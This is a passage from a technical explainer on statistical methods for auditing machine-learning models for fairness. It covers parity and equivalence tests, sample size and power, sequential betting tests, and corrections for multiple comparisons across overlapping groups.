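However, the models were tested on the same 1,000 loans used to train them. In that sample, 35 per cent of the women and 28 per cent of the men defaulted (p = 0.017). A model that memorised every outcome would reproduce that gap and fail demographic parity without using gender or any proxy for it. Flexible models such as neural networks are the most prone to memorising, so the result is weaker evidence of a proxy than it looks.

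A second dataset, on Taiwanese credit-card customers, was large enough to test the models on 8,575 people who were not in the training data. XGBoost and the neural network failed the demographic parity test, and XGBoost also failed the equal opportunity test.

Small technical choices also changed the verdict. A decision tree trained on the German data without gender passed the test of demographic parity with a p-value of 0.53. When Hurlin and colleagues changed the range of settings the software searched, such as the tree's maximum depth, the new tree failed with a p-value of 0.022. A bank could have used either tree. An audit therefore applies only to the version of the model the auditor tested.

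To trace the failure to particular variables, they gave every applicant the same value of one feature, reran the unchanged model and recalculated the p-value. A feature is a "candidate variable" if fixing it at some value raises the p-value above 0.05. Six of the second tree's 14 features qualified: the loan's duration and purpose, and the applicant's credit history, savings, account status and telephone.

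Recording every applicant as having no telephone raised the p-value from 0.022 to 0.52. Accuracy, measured as the chance that the model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Retraining the tree without a feature was less reliable. The tree still failed the test when retrained without credit history, purpose or savings, perhaps because other features took over the removed feature's role.

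This method finds changes that would let a model pass the test, which is useful to a bank, but it doesn't show that a feature is a proxy. In the earlier example where only income mattered, giving everyone the same income would remove the whole gap, even though income affected repayment directly. Telephone ownership has only a weak association with either gender or default in the German data, so its large effect must come from how this tree combines it with other features. A fixed p-value threshold also makes small changes look decisive. Holding account status at one value raised the p-value only to 0.073, which was enough to qualify, while accuracy fell to 0.742.

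### Choosing the controls

In the sample at the start of this section, the model approved 50 per cent of the majority and 40 per cent of the minority. Suppose the auditor divides those 500 applicants by income.

| | Majority approved | Minority approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 168 of 240 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Lower income | 32 of 160 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Everyone | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

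Within each income band, there is no gap. As with department in the Berkeley admissions, we cannot tell from the numbers whether controlling for income is legitimate. If the two classes were neighbourhoods instead of income bands, controlling for them could hide the model's use of neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

Controlling for a variable can also create a disparity. Suppose the model approves all higher-income applicants and no others. Half of the majority and half of the minority have higher incomes, so the model approves 50 per cent of each group. Before the model runs, staff select some applications for extra checks, which don't affect its predictions. They select every lower-income applicant and, out of prejudice, half of the higher-income minority applicants. Among the checked applicants, the model approves none of the 200 from the majority and 25 of the 75 from the minority. An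 auditor who controls for extra checks would conclude that the model favours the minority, although the only unequal treatment was against the minority. Both race and income affect who gets checked, so comparing majority and minority applicants with the same check status means comparing people with different incomes.

Using software to choose the classes still requires judgement. To test conditional demographic parity, Hurlin and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group similar German borrowers into two classes. The p-values barely changed, going from 0.073 to 0.059 for logistic regression without gender, for example. Two classes are a crude way to make borrowers comparable, so this is only weak evidence about whether legitimate differences in risk explain the gap. With many more classes, each would contain few women, and the classes might begin to separate women from men.

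They also point out that conditional parity can harm the group it is meant to protect. Women have fewer severe car accidents than men with the same driving record, so an insurer that must charge both the same price will overcharge women. Whether that counts as unfair depends on whether sex itself may affect the price, which is a legal question.

The auditor should choose controls based on the causal assumptions they stated before the audit. For disputed controls such as neighbourhood, the auditor can report the gap with and without them, so that a regulator can see how much the verdict depends on including them.

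## Sample size and the difference between no evidence and evidence of none

Suppose a bank's model approves 50 per cent of majority applicants and 49 per cent of minority applicants. Whether the two-proportion test rejects demographic parity depends on how many applicants the auditor has data on.

| People in each group | Standard error | z | p-value | 95 per cent interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
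| 500 | 3.16 points | 0.32 | 0.75 | −5.2 to 7.2 points |
| 5,000 | 1.00 points | 1.00 | 0.32 | −1.0 to 3.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.32 points | 3.16 | 0.002 | 0.4 to 1.6 points |

A ten-point gap, 50 against 40 per cent, has a p-value of 0.15 if each group has only 100 people. An auditor who ranked lenders by p-value would therefore rank a large bank with a one-point gap above a small bank with a ten-point gap.

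### How many people an audit needs

An auditor can work out in advance how many people a test needs. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true approval rates, Δ the gap between them and n the number of people in each group. The standard error of the observed gap is √(v/n), where v = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

At the 5 per cent level, the test rejects if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around Δ in a bell curve, and 80 per cent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80 per cent power, Δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting Δ = 2.80 × √(v/n) and solving for n gives

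n = 7.85 × v / Δ²

For rates of 50 and 45 per cent, v is 0.4975 and Δ² is 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 1,560 people in each group. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the required sample grows quickly as the gap shrinks. A ten-point gap (50 against 40 per cent) requires about 385 people per group, and a one-point gap (50 against 49) requires about 39,200.

If the groups differ in size, the test's power depends mostly on the smaller one. Suppose nine applicants in ten belong to the majority. Detecting a difference between rates of 50 and 45 per cent then requires about 860 minority applicants and 7,780 majority applicants, nearly three times as many people in total as with equal groups. Even with unlimited data on the majority, the auditor would still need about 780 minority applicants.

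Testing equalised odds takes even more data, because it compares only people with the same outcome. In a hospital dataset used in *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true-positive rates by race uses 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in the other. If the rates are near 50 per cent, a test on groups that small reaches 80 per cent power only if the gap is at least about 33 percentage points. Even that figure is optimistic, because the stays come from 38 and 24 patients and so are not all independent.

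### Tests for small groups

When an audit combines characteristics, groups such as older Hispanic women soon become too small for the normal approximation. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a procedure that switches between two tests depending on the group's size. It starts from the numbers of people approved and refused inside and outside the group. The *parity gap* is the group's approval rate minus everyone else's.

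If all four counts are at least 30, the procedure uses a Wald test, which Ferrara and colleagues justify with a central limit theorem. The four sample proportions are jointly normal in large samples, and the parity gap is a smooth function of them, so the estimated gap is approximately normal. Its variance is the usual one for two separate proportions, so this is the same Wald test as in the previous section. The theorem is useful mainly because it also covers other smooth functions of such counts, including the ratio of two approval rates and the gap in true-positive rates.

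The Wald test fails in very small groups because it estimates the variance from the group's own rate of favourable predictions. In the Adult data, one test sample contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other". The model predicted a low income for both, so their rate of favourable predictions and its estimated variance were both zero. The 95 per cent Wald interval for the parity gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, a width of only 1.2 points despite the group's size. A bootstrap gave the same interval because the group's rate was zero in every resample.

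If any count is below 30, the procedure uses a *Bayesian* test. The auditor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the four cell probabilities before seeing the data. The default is a flat Dirichlet distribution, under which every set of four probabilities that sum to 1 is equally plausible. Combining the prior with the observed counts gives the *posterior*, another Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are the four counts with one added to each. The auditor then draws many sets of probabilities from the posterior and calculates the parity gap for each. The middle 95 per cent of these gaps form a *credible interval*, and the test rejects parity if the interval excludes zero. For the two girls, the interval runs from −19.0 to 48.8 points, so the test does not reject parity.

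The choice of prior can matter more than the data in a group this small. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data. The strongest of these gave the same two girls in the audit an interval from −19.5 to 0.0 points, on the edge of rejection.

#### The smallest group that can fail

Ferrara and colleagues chart how many members of a group the model must refuse before the test can find the group disadvantaged. If the model refuses 30 per cent of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 members of a group of 10. If it refuses half of people overall, it must refuse at least 9 of the 10. If it refuses 90 per cent, the test can't find a group of fewer than 35 disadvantaged, even if the model refuses every member.

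This calculation reproduces the last figure. Suppose the rest of the population is so large that its 10 per cent approval rate is known exactly. With a flat prior, if the model refuses all n members of a group, the posterior probability that the group's true approval rate is above 10 per cent is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. The test rejects when this probability is below 2.5 per cent, which first happens at 35 members, where it is 2.25 per cent, compared with 2.503 per cent at 34.

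In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the range below such limits a "no-power zone" and describes the limit as the smallest detectable disparity for a group of a given size. But a test on a group just outside the zone can still have little power. If the model's true refusal rate for a group of 35 is 97 per cent, the chance that it refuses all 35 is only 34 per cent. The chart shows when the test can reject the null hypothesis, but an auditor needs a power calculation to know whether a rejection is likely.

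#### Experiments and error rates

Ferrara and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data and 20 of the Adult data. They tested groups defined by race, age and sex, alone and in combination, and compared the results with a rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the rule flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their procedure never did. For a large group in the Adult data, the gap was below 10 points but statistically significant.

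They also weighted each gap by the group's share of the population, and found that no single threshold on the weighted gap separated violations from non-violations. However, they used their own test to decide which gaps were violations, so this result shows only that the two methods disagree.

The cut-off of 30 seems safe. Across all groups and splits of the Adult data, the procedure flagged 1,159 violations when it used the Wald test for counts as low as 1. The total fell to 1,097 at a cut-off of 20 and barely changed at higher cut-offs. The two tests seem to agree once every count reaches about 20, but this doesn't prove that either has the right error rate.

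None of the experiments measured how often the Bayesian test rejects when parity holds. The paper describes its credible intervals as "calibrated for any sample size", but a Bayesian interval is calibrated only on average over the prior. If true approval rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. At any particular rate, the share can be higher or lower. The false-rejection rates below are calculated from the binomial distribution, again with the overall refusal rate treated as known.

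| Group size | Refused overall | Refusals in the group that lead to rejection | False rejections under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 30% | 0, or at least 6 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 50% | At most 1, or at least 9 | 2.1% |
| 35 | 90% | At most 28, or all 35 | 8.0% |

The first row is the oddest. If the model refuses 90 per cent of people and approves the only member of some group, the test classifies the model as favouring that group, even though the approval would happen by chance one time in ten.

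The Bayesian test still improves on the Wald test, which would falsely reject 16 per cent of the time in the second row, but it does not hold the error rate at 5 per cent. An auditor who needs that guarantee can use an exact binomial test, which would require 7 refusals out of 10 to reject in the second row instead of 6.

### Why a pass can mean very little

A test may fail to reject parity because there is no disparity or because there is too little data to show one. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) add in *KAISEN*, a study of audits of clinical risk models, that the auditor may also have examined the wrong features. They point out that the printed result looks the same in every case.

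The more power a test has, the more evidence a non-significant result provides against a gap. Suppose the true approval rates are 50 and 40 per cent and the auditor has 100 people in each group. The test has about 30 per cent power, so it gives a non-significant result 70 per cent of the time. If there were no gap, it would do so 95 per cent of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with no gap as with a ten-point gap, which is hardly any evidence against the ten-point gap. With 1,000 people in each group, it is about 180 times as likely, which is strong evidence.

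If a non-significant result counts as a pass, a firm benefits from having little data. Huang and Hooker find this problem in a draft Colorado insurance rule, under which an insurer fails only if the racial gap in its approval rates is both statistically significant and larger than 5 percentage points. With 200 applicants in each group and approval rates near 50 per cent, a gap would have to reach about 9.8 points to be significant, so an insurer with an observed gap of 9 points would pass.

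### Equivalence tests

An *equivalence test* reverses the hypotheses. The auditor chooses a *margin* δ, the largest gap that is acceptable, and tests

H₀: |Δ| ≥ δ against H₁: |Δ| < δ

Rejecting the null hypothesis is now evidence that the gap is small. Donald Schuirmann developed the standard method in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two versions of a medicine behave alike. It consists of *two one-sided tests*, one of the hypothesis that the gap is δ or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −δ or less. If d is the observed gap and SE its standard error, the model passes at the 5 per cent level if

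(δ − d)/SE > 1.645 and (δ + d)/SE > 1.645

A model passes both one-sided tests when the 90 per cent confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −δ and δ. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting that interval with the margin, so that readers can see whether a different margin would have changed the verdict. The interval is 90 per cent because each end corresponds to a one-sided 5 per cent test. Running two tests does not require a stricter threshold, because the model must pass both. If the true gap is 6 points and the margin is 5, a false pass requires rejecting the hypothesis that the gap is at least 5, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

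Huang and Hooker use the interval to reach one of three verdicts. A model passes if the interval is entirely within the margin and fails if it is entirely outside. If the interval crosses the margin, the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass.

#### A case that neither test can settle

Suppose an auditor collects 1,560 people in each group, the number calculated above. The model approves 50 per cent of the majority and 47 per cent of the minority, a difference with a standard error of 1.79 points. The margin is 5 points.

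The significance test gives z = 3/1.79 = 1.68 and a p-value of 0.09, so it does not reject parity. The equivalence test requires two statistics to exceed 1.645. The first, (5 + 3)/1.79 = 4.47, does, but the second, (5 − 3)/1.79 = 1.12, does not. The 90 per cent interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points, which extends past the 5-point margin. The auditor has shown neither that a gap exists nor that any gap is acceptably small.

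More data with the same observed gap would change both results.

| People in each group | 90 per cent interval | Significance test of parity | Equivalence test, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −2.2 to 8.2 points | Does not reject | Insufficient information |
| 1,560 | 0.1 to 5.9 points | Does not reject | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 | 1.4 to 4.6 points | Rejects (p = 0.003) | Pass |

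With 5,000 people in each group, the gap is statistically significant and the model passes. The two results are consistent because the gap is probably real and probably smaller than 5 points.

An equivalence test needs its own power calculation. With 1,560 people in each group, a bank with no gap would pass only about 75 per cent of the time, and one with a true gap of 3 points about 30 per cent of the time. Raising these figures to 80 per cent would take about 1,710 people per group with no gap and 7,700 with a 3-point gap. When the true gap is zero, Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula gives about 1,240 people per group, which is too few because the formula accounts for only one of the two one-sided tests. A sample of that size would give 60 per cent power instead of 80.

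### Who has to prove what

With 1,560 people in each group and a 5-point margin, the bank passes the equivalence test if the observed gap is below about 2.1 points. A regulator who had to prove a violation would need an observed gap above about 7.9 points. If the gap falls between those figures, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put the burden of proving a violation on the regulator. Their null hypothesis is that the gap is no larger than the tolerance. They calculate the test's threshold by assuming that the gap equals the tolerance, where a false accusation is most likely. In large samples, this keeps the rate of false accusations to at most 5 per cent, and the rate approaches zero if the gap is smaller than the tolerance. The test also gives a lower confidence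 bound for the gap. A bound of 6 points would prove that the bank had exceeded a 5-point tolerance. In the example above, the bound would be about 0.1 points, which suggests a gap but is far too low to prove a violation.

Tang and colleagues argue that missing a violation can be worse than a false alarm when a test is used for early warning. They propose separate screening tests that deliberately reject more than 5 per cent of the time when the gap equals the tolerance. A regulator could use a screening test to choose which lenders to investigate and the stricter test to decide whether to penalise them.

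Huang and Hooker want the firm to prove compliance because it controls the system. This also removes the reward for having little data, since a small sample makes an equivalence test harder to pass. But small firms may be unable to pass however fair they are. If a lender has 100 minority applicants and approves about half of them, the 90 per cent interval extends at least 8 points on either side of the observed gap, so it cannot fit within a 5-point margin. Requiring proof from the firm therefore seems reasonable only if a finding of "insufficient information" does not lead to a penalty. Huang and Hooker suggest collecting more data or following an escalation procedure agreed in advance. For a small lender, that could mean pooling several years of applications.

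The margin can matter more than any of this. All 34 Illinois insurers failed Huang and Hooker's test, but half of them would have passed if only the looser limit of 25 per cent had applied. For the other 17, the published intervals imply 9 failures and 8 cases of insufficient information. (The paper says that no interval comes near the looser limit, but those nine lie entirely above it.)

The margin is the largest inequality considered acceptable, which no statistical calculation can determine. Firms benefit from a wide margin, so a regulator or legislature should set it before anyone sees the data. It also matters whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. A margin of 5 percentage points would allow approval rates of 10 per cent for majority applicants and 5.5 per cent for minority applicants, who would then be little more than half as likely to be approved. Huang and Hooker took their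 margins from existing regulatory standards and suggest that future work could base them on what the excess premiums cost consumers.

With any fixed margin, small changes can also alter verdicts on results close to it. *Same Model, Different People* reran models while changing only how the computer carried out the arithmetic. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose 95 per cent interval contained the 5-point criterion, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. Some equivalence verdicts, however, changed even when the interval did not contain the criterion.

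### Checking repeatedly as data arrive

Collecting more data and testing again after an inconclusive result inflates the error rate, because each test is another chance for a false rejection. If an auditor tests parity at the 5 per cent level at equally spaced points as data accumulate, and stops at the first rejection, the chance of rejecting a fair model is 8 per cent with two tests, 14 per cent with five and 25 per cent with twenty. With no limit on the number of tests, the auditor is certain to reject a fair model eventually. A bank that kept collecting data until it passed an equivalence test would inflate the chance of a false pass in the same way.

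*Sequential tests* allow for repeated checking. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one as a game. An imaginary gambler who suspects the model of being unfair starts with 1 unit of money. At each step the auditor receives one prediction from each group, Ŷ₀ and Ŷ₁, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a bet λ between −1 and 1. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

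1 + λ(Ŷ₀ − Ŷ₁)

With a bet of 0.2, wealth rises by 20 per cent if the model approves only the person from group 0, falls by 20 per cent if it approves only the person from group 1, and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same approval rate, the average multiplier is 1 whatever the bet, so the gambler cannot expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore check after every prediction and reject parity as soon as wealth reaches 20, while keeping the false rejection rate across all checks within that limit.

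If the approval rates are 50 and 40 per cent, a gambler who knew this would bet 0.2 and reach 20 after about 300 pairs on average. An auditor does not know the rates, so the method estimates the bet from earlier predictions and needs more pairs. Chugg and colleagues show that the expected number of pairs grows roughly in proportion to 1/Δ², as in a fixed-sample calculation, but with an additional logarithmic factor.

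Experiments on credit-default, income and health-insurance data compared the betting test with repeated permutation tests. Without a correction, the permutation tests had far too many false positives. In the few cases where they detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, their false-positive rate was above 50 per cent. Halving the significance level before each new test corrected the excess of false positives but made the permutation tests slower than the betting test to detect unfairness. The betting test also stayed valid in an experiment that replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, so it is suitable for monitoring a model that a firm regularly retrains.

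If the audit ends before wealth reaches 20, the auditor may draw one random number between 0 and 1 and reject if wealth is at least 20 times that number. With a final wealth of 5, the model has a 25 per cent chance of failing. The bound on the total error rate still holds, but a regulator would struggle to defend a penalty that depended on a random draw.

Chugg and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance ε, in which the multiplier is 1 + λ(Ŷ₀ − Ŷ₁ − ε). A second game covers gaps in the other direction, and the auditor rejects if either gambler's wealth reaches 40. The paper's range of bets includes negative values, which would break the guarantee. If the approval rates are equal and ε is 0.05, a bet of −0.1 has an average multiplier of 1.005, so the gambler's wealth would eventually reach 40 and the auditor would reject a fair model. Allowing only bets of zero or more solves the problem.

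That version tests for violations, so failing to reject is again weak evidence of compliance. To show compliance, the auditor can reverse the bets by multiplying wealth by 1 + λ(ε − Ŷ₀ + Ŷ₁), and run a matching game for the other direction. If the true gap is ε or more, this multiplier averages 1 or less. The model passes once wealth has reached 20 in both games, which makes this a sequential equivalence test.

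#### Auditing through a limited number of queries

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies an outside auditor who can only submit cases to a model and see its outputs. The auditor tolerates a gap of up to 5 points and can make up to 4,000 queries. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above 5 points and the best explanation with a smaller gap. The audit declares a violation if the first fits at least 16 times as well as the second, and compliance if the second fits at least 4.75 times as well as the first. It therefore needs much less evidence to declare compliance than to declare a violation.

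The audits tested neural networks that predict income, using the Adult data and the American Community Survey, and each was run 20 times. The table shows four of the audits in which the auditor saw only the model's decisions. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people whose income was actually high.

| Data and criterion | True gap | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive | Average queries |
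|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| Community Survey, demographic parity | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| Community Survey, equal opportunity | 0.9 points | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1,257 |

The audit is quick when the gap is far above the tolerance but usually inconclusive when the gap is close to it. Access to the model's raw internal scores reduced the average number of queries for the second row from 2,349 to 708. But an audit that uses scores compares their averages instead of the model's decisions, and the two comparisons can give different results.

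The thresholds of 16 and 4.75 come from Abraham Wald's sequential test of one exact hypothesis against another. Here each hypothesis covers a range of gaps, and the auditor picks the best-fitting gap in each range after seeing the data, so Wald's error guarantees do not apply. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge this and call the thresholds "operational". In the last row, a compliant model failed the audit in 2 of 20 runs. Twenty runs are too few for this result to show that the error rate exceeds 5 per cent, but a regulator planning to impose penalties would be safer with the betting test, whose error rate has a proven limit.

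## Multiple comparisons

Each test adds another chance of a false rejection, whether an auditor tests one gap repeatedly or many gaps once. Most audits involve many tests. CryptoCredit tested 87 features against a single attribute. An auditor may also test several sensitive attributes, several fairness criteria, every cut-off a lender might use and each new version of the model.

Combinations of attributes add the most tests, because n yes-or-no attributes define 2ⁿ groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which together define 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups before counting age.

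The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. For 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64 if every null hypothesis is true. An auditor who tests 87 true null hypotheses at the same level can expect 87 × 0.05 = 4.35 false rejections, and one who tests 2,592 can expect about 130.

### Three corrections for the same ten tests

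Suppose a bank has ten branches, and an auditor tests at each one whether men and women have the same approval rate. Different people apply at each branch, so the tests are independent. Six of the ten invented p-values below are under 0.05.

| Branch | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | All three methods |
| B | 0.0053 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
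| C | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| D | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| E | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| F | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | None |
| G | 0.12 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | None |
| H | 0.30 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | None |
| I | 0.55 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | None |
| J | 0.81 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | None |

In the **Bonferroni correction**, the auditor divides the significance level by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.05/10 = 0.005. Only branch A fails. The chance of at least one false rejection cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the familywise error rate is at most 10 × 0.005 = 5 per cent. This limit holds even if false rejections can happen together, although *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, an online notebook, objects that adding up the chances assumes they never do. For ten independent tests the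 true rate is 4.9 per cent, only slightly below the limit.

**Holm.** The auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Branch B passes the second comparison, since 0.0053 is below 0.0056. Branch C fails the third, so the auditor rejects two hypotheses. Holm also keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5 per cent. Suppose seven of the ten null hypotheses are true. When the auditor first reaches a true one, at most three others have been rejected, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/7, which is the Bonferroni threshold for seven tests. Holm rejects everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, though it is simpler.

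**Benjamini-Hochberg.** The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.005, the second smallest with 2 × 0.005, and so on up to 10 × 0.005. The last p-value below its threshold belongs to branch E, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis for branch E and for every branch with a smaller p-value. That includes branch D, even though its p-value is above its own threshold. This method controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of rejections that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no rejections. At the 5 per cent level, an auditor who flags many groups over many audits can expect at most about one flag in twenty to be wrong. If every null hypothesis is true, any rejection makes the share 100 per cent, so the method also limits the familywise error rate to 5 per cent.

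### One joint test or ten separate ones

The auditor could instead run a single test of whether all ten gaps are zero. Because the branches are independent, the joint Wald statistic is the sum of the ten squared z statistics, which is 44.1 here. The threshold for ten degrees of freedom is 18.3, so the auditor rejects the hypothesis that men and women have equal approval rates at every branch. A single test needs no correction, but it does not show which branches have gaps.

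The joint test has more power when there are many small gaps, as in the earlier example of ten features that were each 1.5 standard errors from zero. Separate tests are better at finding one large gap. Suppose one branch's gap is 3 standard errors from zero and the squared z statistics of the other nine average 1, as they would under the null hypothesis. Then W is 18, just short of the threshold, with a p-value of 0.055. The separate test of that one branch has a p-value of 0.0027, which is still significant after a Bonferroni correction.

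*Common (mis)uses and ways forward in multiple comparison adjustments*, from the health equity research programme Evidence for Action, describes a common procedure in which the analyst runs a joint test and, if it rejects, compares the groups one by one. According to the paper, the joint test makes any further correction redundant. That is true for two comparisons but not for ten. If one branch has a very large gap, the joint test will almost always reject, and the auditor will then test nine fair branches without a correction. At least one of those nine will fail by chance 37 per cent of the time.

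### Correlation between tests

The 64 per cent familywise error rate for 20 tests assumes that the tests are independent. If every pair of test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, the rate is about 42 per cent, and if they are perfectly correlated it is 5 per cent. The average number of false rejections is one in all three cases, but when the tests are correlated, false rejections are more likely to occur together.

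With one sensitive attribute and fixed regressors, the tests for coefficient shifts in all 87 features share a single t statistic, so either all of them are significant or none is. The average of 4.35 false rejections comes from 87 false rejections in 5 per cent of samples and none in the rest. A Bonferroni correction would divide the level by 87 although there is really only one test, which would lower the familywise error rate from 5 to 0.06 per cent.

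Groups in an audit often overlap. Young women, for example, are counted among both women and young people. An auditor can allow for this by working out the distribution of the largest test statistic under chance alone and comparing each result with that distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test already does this for decision thresholds, since its critical value allows for the search over all of them.

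### Auditing many overlapping groups

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2024) applies the same idea to groups. The method needs only a model's predictions for people outside the training data. A group's *disparity* is its average on some measure, such as error rate, minus a target, such as the average for everyone.

1. Draw a new sample of people from the data, with replacement, and recalculate every group's disparity.
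2. Find how far each new disparity is from the original one, and record the largest of these distances after scaling.
3. Repeat this hundreds of times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded distances.
4. Use that figure, scaled back for each group, as the margin of error around its disparity.

The scaling makes the margins shrink as group size grows, roughly as ordinary Wald intervals do. Without it, the smallest groups would determine the largest distance, because their averages vary the most, and every group would get their wide margin. The method computes every group's average from the same resample, so it accounts for overlap between groups. In large samples, the bounds hold for all groups at once with 95 per cent probability, so an auditor may choose which groups to discuss after seeing the results.

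In Cherian and Candès's simulations, bounds that should have held for all groups 90 per cent of the time did so 81 to 87 per cent of the time with 100 or 200 people, and 88 to 91 per cent with 1,600. They call the gap minimal even in small samples, but the results for 100 or 200 people are less reassuring.

They use these bounds to certify that a disparity is within some limit. To flag groups with excessive disparities, they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They prove that the procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups do not overlap or if the measure is binary, such as whether a prediction is wrong. In the binary case, overlap can only make the p-values rise and fall together, and the procedure still controls the false discovery rate.

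The proof also requires the target to be known in advance, whereas auditors usually estimate it from the same data. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which also flags groups with Benjamini-Hochberg but calculates the p-values differently, makes the same assumption. Cherian and Candès tested how much this assumption matters by predicting Californians' incomes and flagging groups among 89 combinations of age, race and sex. In 1,000 trials with an estimated target, at most 0.5 per cent of flags were false on average, although the method allowed 10 per cent. This is reassuring about false flags, but a method that rarely flags any group would also have a low rate.

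Their main application is to COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 defendants, whom they divided by race, sex and age into 58 or 48 groups (the paper gives both numbers). They flagged groups in which people who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average. Earlier work had found this disparity for African-American defendants. They found it specifically among younger African-Americans, and also flagged nearly every other group under 25. On a second measure, the share of high-risk labels that were correct, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. These groups are nested, so the three flags are closer to one finding than to three.

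Tang and colleagues analysed the same scores without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the 90 per cent level, they report that high-risk labels were right at least 15.4 percentage points less often for white women under 25 than for defendants overall. But they calculated each group's bound separately and then singled out the most extreme, so the 90 per cent level no longer applies to that bound. It is safer to conclude from Cherian and Candès's corrected audit that the gap for this group is more than 5 points.

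### Who pays for each kind of error

Corrections make false accusations against the model's owner less likely, but they also make real harm to people in the groups more likely to go unnoticed. As calculated in the previous section, an auditor needs about 1,560 people in each group to detect a gap between approval rates of 50 and 45 per cent with 80 per cent power. The Bonferroni correction changes that figure as follows.

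| Number of tests | Threshold for each p-value | Power with 1,560 per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 1,560 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 50% | 2,650 |
| 87 | 0.0006 | 26% | 3,650 |
| 2,592 | 0.00002 | 7% | 5,200 |

The loss falls hardest on small groups, which have little power to begin with.

Simulations by Tang and colleagues show the same trade-off with Benjamini-Hochberg. They divided 1,000 people into 26 groups, half of which exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation. Their strict test found 19 per cent of the violating groups, and on average 4 per cent of its flags were false. Their most sensitive screening test found 58 per cent, and 16 per cent of its flags were false. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the screening test flagged at least one group in 90 per cent of audits, while the strict test did so in 5 per cent.

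Another way to handle small groups is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population, as Kearns and others proposed in 2018. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population and still pass. A correction for multiple tests at least applies the same tolerance to every group.

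Whether a correction is necessary also depends on the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist", who presumes that a model is fair until it fails for some group, with a "pessimist", who presumes that it is unfair until it passes for every group. The optimist needs a correction because each additional group is another chance to reject a fair model. The pessimist doesn't need one, because a model that is unacceptable for one group can pass only if the test for that group is wrong, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time however many other groups are tested. However, the pessimist's approach often rejects fair models. If a fair model has a 90 per cent chance of passing for each of ten independent groups, it passes for all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

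### Which tests to count together

The size of the correction depends on which tests the auditor treats as one family. The argument for grouping all of a firm's tests is that any one of them can trigger the same accusation. If a lender fails the audit whenever at least one of 20 groups shows a significant gap, its risk of a false accusation is the familywise error rate, not the 5 per cent error rate of a single test.

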